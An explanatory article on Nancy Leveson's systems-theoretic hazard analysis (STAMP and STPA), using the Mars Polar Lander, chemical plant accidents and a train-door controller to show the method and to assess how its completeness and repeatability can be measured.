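# Measuring safety in complex socio-technical systems with systems-theoretic hazard analysis

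## What it means to treat safety as control

Systems-theoretic hazard analysis identifies in advance how a complex system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it over roughly the past 25 years. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) reports that it is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and less so in chemical processing. Traditional safety engineering looks mainly for broken parts and human error. Leveson starts from the idea that a system can also cause harm when nothing in it has broken, because nothing was keeping its overall behaviour within safe limits.

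The older view has a practical advantage because engineers can count breakages and turn the counts into probabilities, which managers and regulators can compare with a limit. It is much less obvious what to count when safety is treated as control.

### Reliable parts and an unsafe system

The Mars Polar Lander was a NASA spacecraft that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed and Lockheed Martin built. It reached Mars on 3 December 1999, went silent as planned before entering the atmosphere, and never made contact again. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board named premature shutdown of the descent engines as the most probable cause. The board could not confirm this because the lander sent no telemetry on the way down, and it judged six other explanations plausible.

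The board reconstructed the sequence as follows. Each of the three landing legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt usually made the sensors give a false signal, which lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average in tests. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as touchdown, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to register. The software then kept that result in memory.

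About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software was due to start acting on the sensors. It first checked whether any of them was stuck in the "touchdown" position. None was, because the jolt had long passed, so the software treated the sensors as working. It then read the stored touchdown signal and cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a sister lander twice in a chamber under simulated Martian conditions, and both trials produced a false signal long enough to trigger the shutdown.

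Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this a component interaction accident because the noise from the legs was normal and expected, the software responded to it as its requirements specified, and the fault lay in how the two interacted. However, the system-level requirements did prohibit using the sensor data until the lander was close to the surface. JPL's board found that this rule was lost when engineers carried the requirements over into the software specification, and the board described software errors. The software met its specification but violated the system-level requirements, so whether it "failed" depends on which of the two is used as the standard.

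Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* takes a clearer example from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The plant's programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so, just after catalyst had been added to the reactor and as it was starting to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents were released into the atmosphere, an accident that more reliable components would not have prevented.

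Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and a system can have either property without the other. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit breaks may stop trains unnecessarily several times a month, which makes it unreliable, but these failures do not cause collisions.

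A **loss** is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as death, damage or a leak of private data. A **hazard** is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A **safety constraint** is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard. For the lander, the loss was the failure of the mission, the hazard was having the engines off while still well above the ground, and the constraint was that the engines must keep firing until touchdown. A competing constraint required the engines to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. A **socio-technical system** is one whose behaviour depends on people, organisations and rules as well as machines.

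Leveson argues that safety and reliability can differ even for the system as a whole. An engineer might object that this depends on a narrow definition of "reliability". If the word means that the whole system does what its owners need, then a design error is a reliability problem like any other, and a lander that crashes is unreliable. Leveson answers a version of this objection with the example of the leaking chemical plant. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and sparing the neighbours is a constraint on how it may do so. The mission and the constraint can conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but each rupture may do more damage because the pressure inside is higher. The best protections against a nuclear bomb going off by accident also make it less likely to go off when its owners want it to.

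The objector can write the safety constraint into the specification, so that a plant required to make chemicals and release no toxins becomes unreliable as soon as it leaks. This broadens the definition of reliability but does little to help measure safety. Reliability figures typically come from watching many copies of a part wear out or break at random, and design errors, as Leveson points out, are not random events. There is no population of identical landers from which to learn how often a requirement is lost between two documents. Existing reliability figures therefore cover no more under the broader definition than they did before. The dispute is partly about what "reliability" means and partly about what evidence supports a reliability figure.

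### The control loop

Leveson's alternative begins from systems theory, the study of how wholes behave in ways that their parts do not. Properties that arise only when parts interact are called emergent, and Leveson counts safety among them. In her example, engineers can state the reliability of a valve on its own, but they need to know the plant around it to say whether it is safe. If safety arises from interactions, then keeping a system safe means constraining those interactions. The standard engineering model for this is the feedback control loop.

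A *controller*, which may be a person or a machine, issues *commands* to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* from it through sensors, reports or direct observation. The controller uses this feedback to update its *process model*, which is its representation of the state of the process, and chooses commands based on that model. If the model is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even when it follows its rules perfectly and no hardware has failed.

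On the lander, the flight software was the controller and the descent was the controlled process. The leg sensors supplied the feedback, and the process model was a stored true-or-false value for each leg. The value was "true" a minute before the landing. Cutting the engines would have been the right command if that value had been correct. Engineers on the next lander project fixed the fault by adding one line of code that reset the value on every cycle, so an old signal would not stay stored.

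Leveson lists other ways a control loop can go wrong: the rules for choosing commands may be mistaken, feedback may be missing or late, and sensors, actuators or the process itself may break. Component failure is therefore still a cause, but only one of several.

Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) explains accidents as inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. It represents a system as a hierarchy of control loops. Software controls a physical process, and an operator supervises the software. Managers control the operators through procedures, training and staffing, while a regulator controls the company through rules and inspections. Commands go down and feedback comes up. This model of who or what controls what is the *control structure*.

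People in the upper control loops also had chances to catch the lander's problem. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had revealed the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but JPL's board found that nobody raised the matter. The engineer responsible for the sensor was not at the meeting. In the weeks before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. Lockheed Martin then described the software's design and testing to them, which left them with no concern about the signal. In effect, the experts too were relying on an incorrect process model, in their case a model of the software.

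The explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014 carries the picture up to the regulator. In Leveson's analysis, each level had its own mistaken belief or missing feedback:

- **Physical plant.** Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance when the liquid they used to warm the reactors reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, and in doing so it trapped the gas.
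- **Operators.** They took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal start-up and thought the reactor was heating too slowly, so they added heat. Their displays did not give the rate at which the temperature was rising.
- **Company.** The catalyst's composition had changed since the tests that found it harmless in contact with the warming liquid. Nobody had repeated the tests, despite similar incidents at other Shell sites.
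- **Regulator.** Inspectors mostly checked that the right procedures existed on paper, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

Leveson concedes that the official report leaves some of the managers' reasons to conjecture. Explanations of this kind also have a general difficulty, which is that after an explosion an analyst can nearly always find a control that was too weak. A measure of safety would have to identify beforehand which controls are too weak, and by how much, which is harder.

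### Where the idea came from

Little of this was new in the 2000s. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) describes her work as an extension of System Safety, a discipline that American aerospace and defence engineers created in the 1950s to cope with the most dangerous systems of the time. Systems theory predates that discipline.

The organisational side draws most on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who argued in 1997 that major accidents rarely come from a coincidence of independent failures. People throughout an organisation respond to steady pressure to produce more for less in ways that make sense locally, and together they move the system towards the edge of safe operation. An ordinary variation in someone's behaviour then sets off the accident, but if it hadn't, something else would have. Leveson interprets the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India this way. The plant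 had cut staff, put off maintenance and switched off refrigeration well before the night a worker washed out a pipe.

Rasmussen and Inge Svedung had also modeled the system in layers, from government down to the hazardous process. Within each layer, however, they still traced chains of events, and they treated engineering design as an outside input. Leveson's 2004 paper, which introduced STAMP, applied the idea of control to the machine itself and included design and development in the model. Her 2011 book set out tools based on STAMP, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts identify losses and hazards, model the control structure, and then look for unsafe commands and their possible causes.

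### What a measure of safety has to do

In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. Leveson replaces the usual definition, which combines the probability of failures with their severity, with this one. Engineers can use Leveson's definition to decide what to examine, but they still need a way to assign a value to what they find, and what counts as a good value depends on how it will be used.

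A safety measure that works for one purpose may be useless for another. A design team choosing between two touchdown sensors needs to *compare designs*, so its measure must rank the safer sensor higher and, if that sensor costs more, give some idea of how much safety the extra money buys. A regulator deciding whether a plant may open has to judge whether it is *safe enough*, which requires a limit fixed in advance and a measure that means the same thing at every plant. A manager running the plant wants to know whether its *safety is changing*, preferably before an accident happens.

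Part of the reason is the type of scale. Values on an **ordinal scale** have only an order. JPL's board used one when it sorted 33 possible causes of the lander's loss into seven "plausible", 24 "plausible but unsupported" and two "implausible", and it warned that the grades did not imply probabilities. A **ratio scale** has equal units and a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called twice another. Mean time between failures, a common measure of reliability, is on a ratio scale, so 2,000 hours is twice 1,000 hours for any pump.

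An ordinal scale can show that one hazard outranks another, but averages and sums of its grades depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose a team grades hazards as low, medium or high and scores the grades 1, 2 and 3. Design A has one low hazard and one high, design B has two medium ones, and both average 2. Any other numbers in the same order would be equally legitimate. If the team used 1, 2 and 5, design A would average 3 and look worse than B, which would still average 2. If it used 1, 2.5 and 3, A would average 2 and look better than B, which would average 2.5.

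Measures on any scale can also be judged by their **validity**, meaning whether they track what they are supposed to track. A figure for how dependably the lander's leg sensors worked could have been accurate and still been almost no help in predicting whether the lander would survive. Similarly, chemical companies commonly count leaks as a warning sign, but Leveson thinks these counts would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades.

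**Repeatability** means that measuring the same thing again, with the same people or other competent ones, gives nearly the same result. It matters most to managers tracking change. If two teams assess the same plant in the same week and their results differ by 30 per cent, a 10 per cent fall since last year could be due only to a change of team.

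## How the hazard analysis is carried out

STPA starts from the outcomes people want to avoid and works down to the commands, signals and design decisions that could cause them. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and then identify loss scenarios. The usual guide is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). SAE International has since published a 42-page standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which keeps the four steps and lists the documents a team must produce in each. Vernacchia (2025), who chaired the task force, reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on the standard over five years.

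A small example shows how the steps fit together. Thomas (2013) analysed the controller for a train's automatic doors in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised. The version below has one fewer variable than Thomas's.

### Losses and hazards

The first step requires a description of the system, which may be only a concept, and a decision by the stakeholders about which outcomes, called losses, they will not accept. For the train doors, Thomas uses three losses: someone falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or someone is trapped inside during an emergency. Doors that stay shut at a platform and delay passengers are not a safety problem in this analysis because delay is not a listed loss, but they would become one if the railway added it.

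Analysts then draw the system's boundary, usually around whatever its designers can control. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, the wind and the distance to the nearest city affect how many people a nuclear release will harm, but a plant's engineers control neither. They can control the release, so that is the hazard. The train doors have three hazards:

- **H-1:** The doors close on a person in the doorway.
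- **H-2:** The doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform.
- **H-3:** People cannot get out during an emergency.

All three hazards describe the state of the system as a whole. "Door sensor fails" is not a hazard but one possible cause of one, and analysts who start from causes tend to overlook other causes. "The train is moving" is not a hazard either, because a train has to move in normal operation. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

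The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. For example, H-2 becomes the constraint that the doors must not open while the train is moving or is away from a platform. The step produces short numbered lists that link every constraint to a hazard and every hazard to a loss.

The analyst's main decision is how much to include. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, suggests that beginners leave out special operations such as maintenance and restarts, or analyse them separately, and record their decision. Leaving them out saves a lot of work, but an analysis of the doors that excludes maintenance will miss hazards that arise when a technician is kneeling in the doorway.

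### The control structure

In the second step, analysts use the constraints and what they know of the design to assign responsibilities to each controller, human or automated. From these they derive the commands it needs to send and the feedback it needs to receive. The door controller can send four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. It is responsible for letting people out in an emergency, so it needs a signal that indicates when there is one. By the same reasoning, it needs signals that show whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, and whether anyone is in the doorway.

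The resulting diagram labels each command and signal, and comes with notes on each controller's responsibilities. Engineers can draw it before deciding how to build the controllers. The door controller, for example, could be software or a guard with a button. An arrow from the controller to the doors represents a command, to which the doors may not respond. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that has to act in emergencies but receives no information about them.

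Analysts have to decide how much detail to show in the diagram and, especially in organisations, who controls whom. Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes about who controls whom rarely matter much. If analysts draw a command as feedback, they will not examine it in the third step, but they should find the same problem in the fourth, which covers missing and late feedback. A more serious limitation is that the diagram does not show physical proximity or how a fire spreads. Analysts have to remember, two steps later, that a fire near the doors could also destroy the motor that opens them.

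### Unsafe control actions

Analysts next go through the commands one by one and look for situations in which each would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that leads to a hazard.
- It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a continuous command too soon or applies it for too long.

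Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete". They count a command of the wrong strength or in the wrong direction, such as braking too gently, as a case of the second type. However, early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long", which was added to the list in 2011 after Thomas's procedure revealed cases that analysts had missed. Even with the right categories, a team can overlook a situation that belongs in one of them.

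The difficult part is the *context*, meaning the conditions that make a command unsafe. Opening the doors is neither safe nor unsafe until we know what the train is doing. Before Thomas, analysts mostly found contexts by brainstorming. Thomas's procedure breaks the context into variables, lists the values each can take, and has the analysts judge every combination. With three variables of two values each, there are eight contexts:

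| Train | Position | Emergency | Giving "open" | Withholding "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Aligned | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Aligned | Yes | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Misaligned | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Misaligned | Yes | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Aligned | No | Not hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Aligned | Yes | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
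| Stopped | Misaligned | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Misaligned | Yes | Not hazardous | Hazardous |

Giving the command is hazardous in five contexts, and withholding it is hazardous in two. Neither is hazardous in the remaining context, an ordinary stop at a platform, because nobody listed delay as a loss.

Timing needs a separate look. Opening the doors of a stopped train in an emergency is the right thing to do, but doing it late could be fatal. Analysts can now write the results as sentences, merging rows where a variable makes no difference:

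- The door controller gives the "open" command while the train is moving (H-2).
- The door controller gives the "open" command while the train is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency (H-2).
- The door controller does not give the "open" command while the train is stopped and there is an emergency (H-3).
- The door controller gives the "open" command more than X seconds after the train stops in an emergency (H-3).

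The engineers have to supply the value of X. Each sentence can also be turned into a constraint on the controller. The third becomes "the door controller must give the 'open' command whenever the train is stopped and there is an emergency".

Precise contexts lead to more useful constraints. In one of Thomas's examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a visiting vehicle "too early". Replacing "too early" with "while its thrusters are on" gives engineers a specific condition to design against. The context must also describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it. "Opens the doors when it wrongly thinks the train has stopped" mixes the unsafe control action with one of its causes, and analysts identify causes in the fourth step.

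Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if the design already has a safeguard against it. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, and in the worst case the safeguard does not work. They add that nobody would design a controller to behave unsafely just because a backup exists.

The table covers every combination of the variables the analysts chose, but it can miss unsafe control actions if they leave out a relevant variable. Thomas's full example has a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway. Including it adds another unsafe control action, failing to reopen the doors at a platform when they are closing on a person, which the analysts could not have found by checking the eight rows above more carefully.

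### A formal definition

Thomas defines an unsafe control action as a set of four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co):

- **SC** is the source controller, here the door controller.
- **T** is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- **CA** is the control action, or command, here "open doors".
- **Co** is the context, a combination of conditions such as "the train is moving", with no more than one condition for each variable.

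A combination is unsafe only if it can also cause at least one of the hazards from the first step. There are only two types because Thomas handles timing separately, either as part of the context or in an extra column of the table. Stopping a command is treated as a separate command, so the door controller has "stop opening" as well as "open".

With these definitions, a computer can generate the candidates. The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take, and each context yields two candidates per command. The door controller has four commands and eight contexts, so there are 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 candidates, 16 of them for "open". The engineers then strike out the harmless ones, keeping seven for "open". A computer could do this step too if it had a complete and accurate model of how the system behaves, but no such model exists early in a project.

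The number of contexts grows quickly as variables are added, and ten two-valued variables give 1,024. Thomas concedes that this "brute-force" approach takes a lot of time when there are many variables. One remedy is to start with broad variables, such as "emergency" for fire, smoke and toxic gas, and split them up later where the difference matters.

The same definitions allow a computer to derive what the controller should do. Let HP be true when *providing* a command in some context causes a hazard, HNP be true when *not providing* it does, and R be true when the controller is *required* to provide it. Two rules then apply to every controller, command and context:

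- If HP is true, R must be false.
- If HNP is true, R must be true.

The rules forbid opening the doors in five of the eight contexts and require it in two. For the remaining context, an ordinary platform stop, Thomas considers the system's purpose. Passengers need to get on and off, so the controller should open the doors. All eight contexts then reduce to one requirement, that the controller open the doors if the train is stopped and is either aligned with a platform or in an emergency.

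If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no value of R satisfies both rules. The controller will cause a hazard whether or not it gives the command, so the design has to change. A computer can search for such conflicts before anyone has written any control software. It can also look for contexts in which the controller must give a command for the system to fulfill its purpose, but giving it would be hazardous.

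The result of the search depends on how the analysts filled in the table. No row above is hazardous in both columns, so the check would pass. But read literally, H-3 makes it hazardous to keep the doors shut in any emergency, even on a moving train, and H-2 makes it hazardous to open them away from a platform, even to let people escape a fire. On that reading, three of the four emergency contexts would be conflicts, all except the one where the train is stopped at a platform.

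Thomas discusses the moving train as a conflict and suggests letting passengers escape into the next carriage while the train brakes to a halt. The table is correct only if the designers build some such solution. If they don't, the automatic check will not detect the error.

The same problem came up in a larger case study of a valve that shuts off the steam line in a nuclear power plant. Thomas assumed it may be best to leave the valve open to preserve cooling if a steam generator tube has ruptured and other support systems are inadequate. He asks plant experts to review that assumption before anyone relies on the requirements derived from it.

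### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts use the unsafe control actions and the control structure to develop scenarios for how a loss could occur. Some scenarios explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. Its hardware may have failed, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have given it a bad instruction, or its process model may not match reality. Other scenarios explain how a correct command could fail to take effect.

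The controller might not give the "open" command when the train is stopped in an emergency. This could happen if its process model wrongly indicates that there is no emergency or that the train is still moving. Following up the first error leads to a scenario based on Thomas's examples.

In one scenario, a fire breaks out and the train stops, but the controller keeps the doors shut because it receives no emergency signal. The fire detector works by sensing gas, and fumes from the train's batteries have overwhelmed it. Thomas's requirements for this case include a detector that works in the presence of such fumes, a limit on their concentration, sensors that respond to smoke or flames, and a manual emergency lever.

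**The doors do not respond.** The controller detects the fire and gives the "open" command, but the fire has already disabled the motor. The requirement is to design and place the motor so that it withstands a fire. Because the controller gave the correct command, this scenario does not, strictly speaking, explain the unsafe control action. Analysts derive it from the same entry because the context is the same and the passengers are also trapped.

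Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to write down single factors, such as "sensor failure", instead of a scenario. In the first scenario above, the detector may be working as specified, and the problem is its placement near the batteries. An analyst who wrote only "sensor failure" might ask for a second detector of the same kind, which the fumes would also overwhelm.

Knowing which errors in the controller's information are dangerous also helps with the design. If the controller wrongly registers the train as being at a platform, it may open the doors over the track, but the opposite error usually causes only delay. Thomas therefore suggests a platform sensor that reports "not aligned" when it fails. This approach does not work for the motion sensor, because the doors may open on a moving train if it reports "stopped" when it fails, and may stay shut during a fire if it reports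 "moving".

### A more structured way to find scenarios

This step has been the least systematic of the four. Berger says that the handbook describes it "rather vaguely" and offers a list of questions for each part of the control loop instead. A newer procedure from Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, gives the scenarios themselves a fixed form. It divides them into four classes according to where in the loop things go wrong. For the command that the door controller should have given in an emergency, they look like this:

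| Where the problem lies | General form | Example for the train doors |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The signals are right, but the controller does not give the command | The rule for opening the doors always requires a platform, with no exception for emergencies |
| Feedback | The emergency is real, but the signals do not show it | Battery fumes have overwhelmed the fire detector |
| Control path | The controller gives the command, but it does not reach the doors | The fire has disabled the motor |
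| Controlled process | The command reaches the doors, but they do not respond properly | The doors have jammed |

Each of the four types of unsafe control action has its own version of these forms, which makes 16 templates. Analysts fill in the template and look for causes twice, first assuming that something has failed and then assuming that everything works as specified. They find misplaced detectors and missing exceptions in the second search. The templates do not supply the causes, and Thomas notes that these may have to come from experts on the system rather than from the STPA analyst.

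In the older approach, analysts worked backwards from each unsafe control action to individual causes. With the templates, they begin with a few broad scenarios and add detail only where they have not yet found a solution. Suppose the designers fit a handle that lets passengers release the doors mechanically. It would let people out in the first three cases above, whatever the exact cause, so the team could spend less time on the details of battery fumes. But a passenger could pull the handle while the train is moving, which leads to H-2. The team would therefore have to go back to the third step and analyse the handle too.

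Thomas also applies the scheme to the Mars Polar Lander and classifies the false touchdown signal as a feedback problem. However, the software acted on an old stored value, which looks more like a controller problem. An analyst who worked through all the classes would have had two chances to find the fault, so the overlap between classes doesn't hinder the search, though it would matter to anyone counting scenarios by class.

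According to Thomas, analysts have tried the new procedure for eight years on aircraft, cars, spacecraft and software, and in every case they found scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. The procedure takes longer to teach, and it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. These are the developer's own observations, from training slides that give no counts. Analysts may also find something new whenever they examine a system a second time, whatever procedure they use, so a fair test would need separate teams to analyze the same system, each using either the old version or the new one.

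### A list without probabilities

A finished analysis is a set of linked lists. An engineer who wonders why the train needs a smoke detector can follow the links from that requirement to the scenario with the battery fumes, then to the withheld "open" command, to H-3, and to the loss, a person trapped in an emergency. If the railway changes its batteries, engineers can follow the links in the other direction, from the scenarios that mention batteries to the requirements, and check whether those requirements still hold.

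None of the items on these lists has a probability. One reason is that Leveson and Thomas want engineers to use STPA while a system is still a concept, before there is a design whose failure rate they could estimate. Records from older systems are of little help if the new one differs much from them. Leveson and Thomas also report that teams on real projects often dismissed hazards early on as marginal or extremely unlikely when there were realistic ways for them to occur.

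Leveson argues that if hazard analysis waits until the design is finished, changes are so expensive that safety work turns into an effort to show that the system is acceptable. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 came to a similar conclusion about the aircraft's safety work.

Another reason is that failure rates describe random events, and Leveson and Thomas say that neither software nor people behave randomly in this sense. They cite an example requirement from an aviation standard that an aircraft lose all wheel braking on fewer than five in ten million flights. This may have made sense when brakes were hardware with known failure rates, but they think nobody can ensure it for brakes that depend on software.

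Thomas's example involving people is the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery. Operators bypassed the prescribed venting system and released flammable hydrocarbons into the open air. Supervisors encouraged this shortcut because it made start-up much faster, and it had worked many times before. An analyst might still have treated it as a human error with a small probability.

Ignorance of the fault is the stronger of the two reasons for leaving probability out. Even if software always responds in the same way, the conditions that trigger a fault can occur more or less often. The false touchdown signal on the Mars lander varied in length, so engineers who knew about the fault could have estimated how often the signal would last long enough to trigger it. But they would have fixed the fault once they knew about it, and before then they had no reason to make the estimate.

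This reasoning does not cover the scenarios on the list that involve ordinary hardware, such as a door motor. Failure rates may well exist for that hardware, but STPA leaves those rates out too. The new standard has an appendix on risk estimation, as Vernacchia notes, but the four steps do not depend on it. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. This ranking does not help a railway choose between a better fire detector and a fireproof motor when it can afford only one this year, because both protect against the same loss.

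## How complete and repeatable the analysis is

A finished STPA contains no probabilities, but many parts of it can be counted. The simplest measures are the number of unsafe control actions found, the share of contexts examined, and the share of safety constraints that have a verified control. A project can calculate these from its own lists with almost no extra work. They help in managing the analysis but are a poor guide to how safe the system is.

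### What the counts measure

In the train-door example, the analysts judged whether giving or withholding the "open" command would be hazardous in each of eight contexts. Seven of the 16 cases were hazardous. If a colleague added a variable for day or night, every row would split in two and the table would have 14 hazardous cases, even though the train was the same.

Analysts can also have a good reason to split a variable. If they replace "emergency: yes or no" with "none, fire, smoke or toxic gas", they may notice that the detector responds to only one of these. This changes the count too:

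| How the analysts describe the situation | Contexts | Cases | Hazardous cases | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, position, emergency | 8 | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| The same, plus day or night | 16 | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Motion, position, three kinds of emergency or none | 16 | 32 | 15 | 47% |

Dividing by the number of cases corrects for the irrelevant variable but not for the useful one. Merging rows that differ only in an irrelevant detail works better. Leaving timing aside, it reduces all three versions to the same three sentences. But the number of sentences depends partly on style. An analyst could join the two sentences about opening the doors at the wrong time with "or" and report two unsafe control actions instead of three.

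A bigger problem is that the count does not fall when safeguards make the train safer. A mechanical lock that holds the doors shut while the train moves would leave all seven cases on the list, and a release handle for passengers would add new ones. *Safety Process Measurement* (Caseley, 2003), a review for the British defence ministry, gives a similar example from aircraft. Fitting a weather radar and adding a hold for dangerous chemicals both add hazards to the list, but the radar may make an accident less likely, while the hold probably makes one more likely.

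The share of contexts examined has a different weakness, because the analysts choose the denominator. A team that fills in all eight rows has examined 100 per cent of its contexts, even if it forgot to ask whether anyone is standing in the doorway. Adding that question doubles the number of contexts to 16, of which the team has covered at best the eight where the doorway is empty. Its coverage therefore falls to at most 50 per cent, although it now understands the system better.

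The share of constraints with a verified control gives every constraint equal weight. If a railway has verified controls for two of its three constraints, the figure is 67 per cent whether the third concerns doors opening while the train is at full speed or doors opening slightly late. Splitting one of the verified constraints into two raises the figure to 75 per cent. Engineers may also verify a control against the wrong document. The Mars lander's software met its specification, but the specification omitted the crucial rule.

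Within one project, the same numbers are useful if the lists stay fixed. An empty cell or a constraint without a test is a specific gap that someone can close. Counts also help in planning the work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions, at four per command, and 320 loss scenarios, at four per unsafe control action. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, cite a project that tracked its hazards from identification to closure and found this useful for managing its safety work. The numbers don't help a regulator compare two plants, because each plant's analysts draw up their own lists.

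### Comparisons with older methods

The case that STPA is more complete than other methods also depends largely on counts. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* reports that in all of the many comparisons with older methods it refers to, analysts using STPA found every scenario that the others found and many more, often involving software or no failure. In some cases the system had already had an accident unknown to the analysts, and only those using STPA found its cause. Such an accident is a good test because nobody can adjust the answer afterwards, but it tests for only one hazard. The handbook's summary also comes from the method's developers.

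*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports one of the few comparisons with random assignment. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, who work at the University of Stuttgart, did not invent STPA but have built software for it. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven to analyze train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used STPA on one system, fault trees on another, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on the third. In FMEA, analysts list the ways each component can fail and work out the effects. After each session of up to two hours, the group handed in a shared list of software safety requirements.

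| Average over three systems | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" of requirements | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, although they come from only nine lists. The experiment measured recall as a share of everything the groups reported with any of the three methods, whereas recall normally means the share of the true items that someone found. The three averages add up to exactly 1, as they would if each method's count were divided by the sum of the counts without merging duplicates. On that measure, three groups that all produced the same perfect list would score a third each. The experiment therefore shows that students using STPA wrote down about 36 per cent more requirements than students using FMEA, in about 23 per cent more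 time, but it doesn't show how many requirements anyone missed.

The coverage figures are less sensitive to the number of requirements, because ten requirements of one type count once. STPA's lead over FMEA in coverage is small. The researchers also took the types partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA because the method was built around that classification.

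In a Norwegian master's thesis, *SafeT-Next Generation Safety Assessment Framework for Railway*, Hansen (2018) ran an STPA workshop on a new system for protecting people who work on railway tracks. The participants identified 44 unsafe control actions. Earlier in the same project, analysts had identified four hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team looks for ways that a system could deviate from its intended behaviour, and eight failure modes with an FMEA. Hansen concluded that STPA had revealed more and was the better choice for complex systems.

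However, the three methods identify different kinds of items. Hansen matched the four HAZOP hazards to nine of the unsafe control actions, and the eight failure modes to 14. On that basis, STPA's lead is about five to one over HAZOP, rather than eleven to one, and about three to one over FMEA. The analyses also differed in scope, as the HAZOP covered the whole system while the STPA and the FMEA covered only the function that secures the work area. The STPA came last, so its participants could also build on knowledge from earlier in the project.

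Hansen then went through the 44 again, taking account of existing safety barriers, and eight remained. Unlike the original count, this one would fall if the railway added a safeguard. But to reach it, Hansen had to assume that every listed barrier works, which STPA analysts try to avoid.

*Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017), a thesis that Leveson co-supervised, compared STPA with an industry-standard risk assessment on a partly automated process at an aerospace factory. One strength of the design is that the two teams had similar composition but few members in common, and did their analyses months apart. Another is that a newly trained employee led the STPA team, while a longtime company expert led the other. Peper concluded that STPA was better equipped for modern factories. But the quality criteria, which the company's staff helped to choose, included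 whether a method covers software, management and the reasons for human mistakes. Leveson designed STPA to cover these things, so a good score confirms that it has the intended scope, but not that the team found most of the factory's hazards.

The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation for electricity companies, compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and another method for digital control systems in nuclear plants. It was more cautious than the handbook, concluding that no single method, as it stood, could deal with all the hazards, and it suggested combining two established ones.

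### Scoring against a benchmark

The Stuttgart experiment, the railway thesis and the factory study all lacked a known set of true hazards to score against. Human factors researchers have tried substituting a separately prepared benchmark analysis, which lets them count hits, misses and false alarms.

McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared four methods on a hypothetical workplace where people lift and carry loads. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate, and it ranked first on a coefficient that combines the two kinds of error. But only one analyst used each method, so the result could reflect differences in the analysts' skill.

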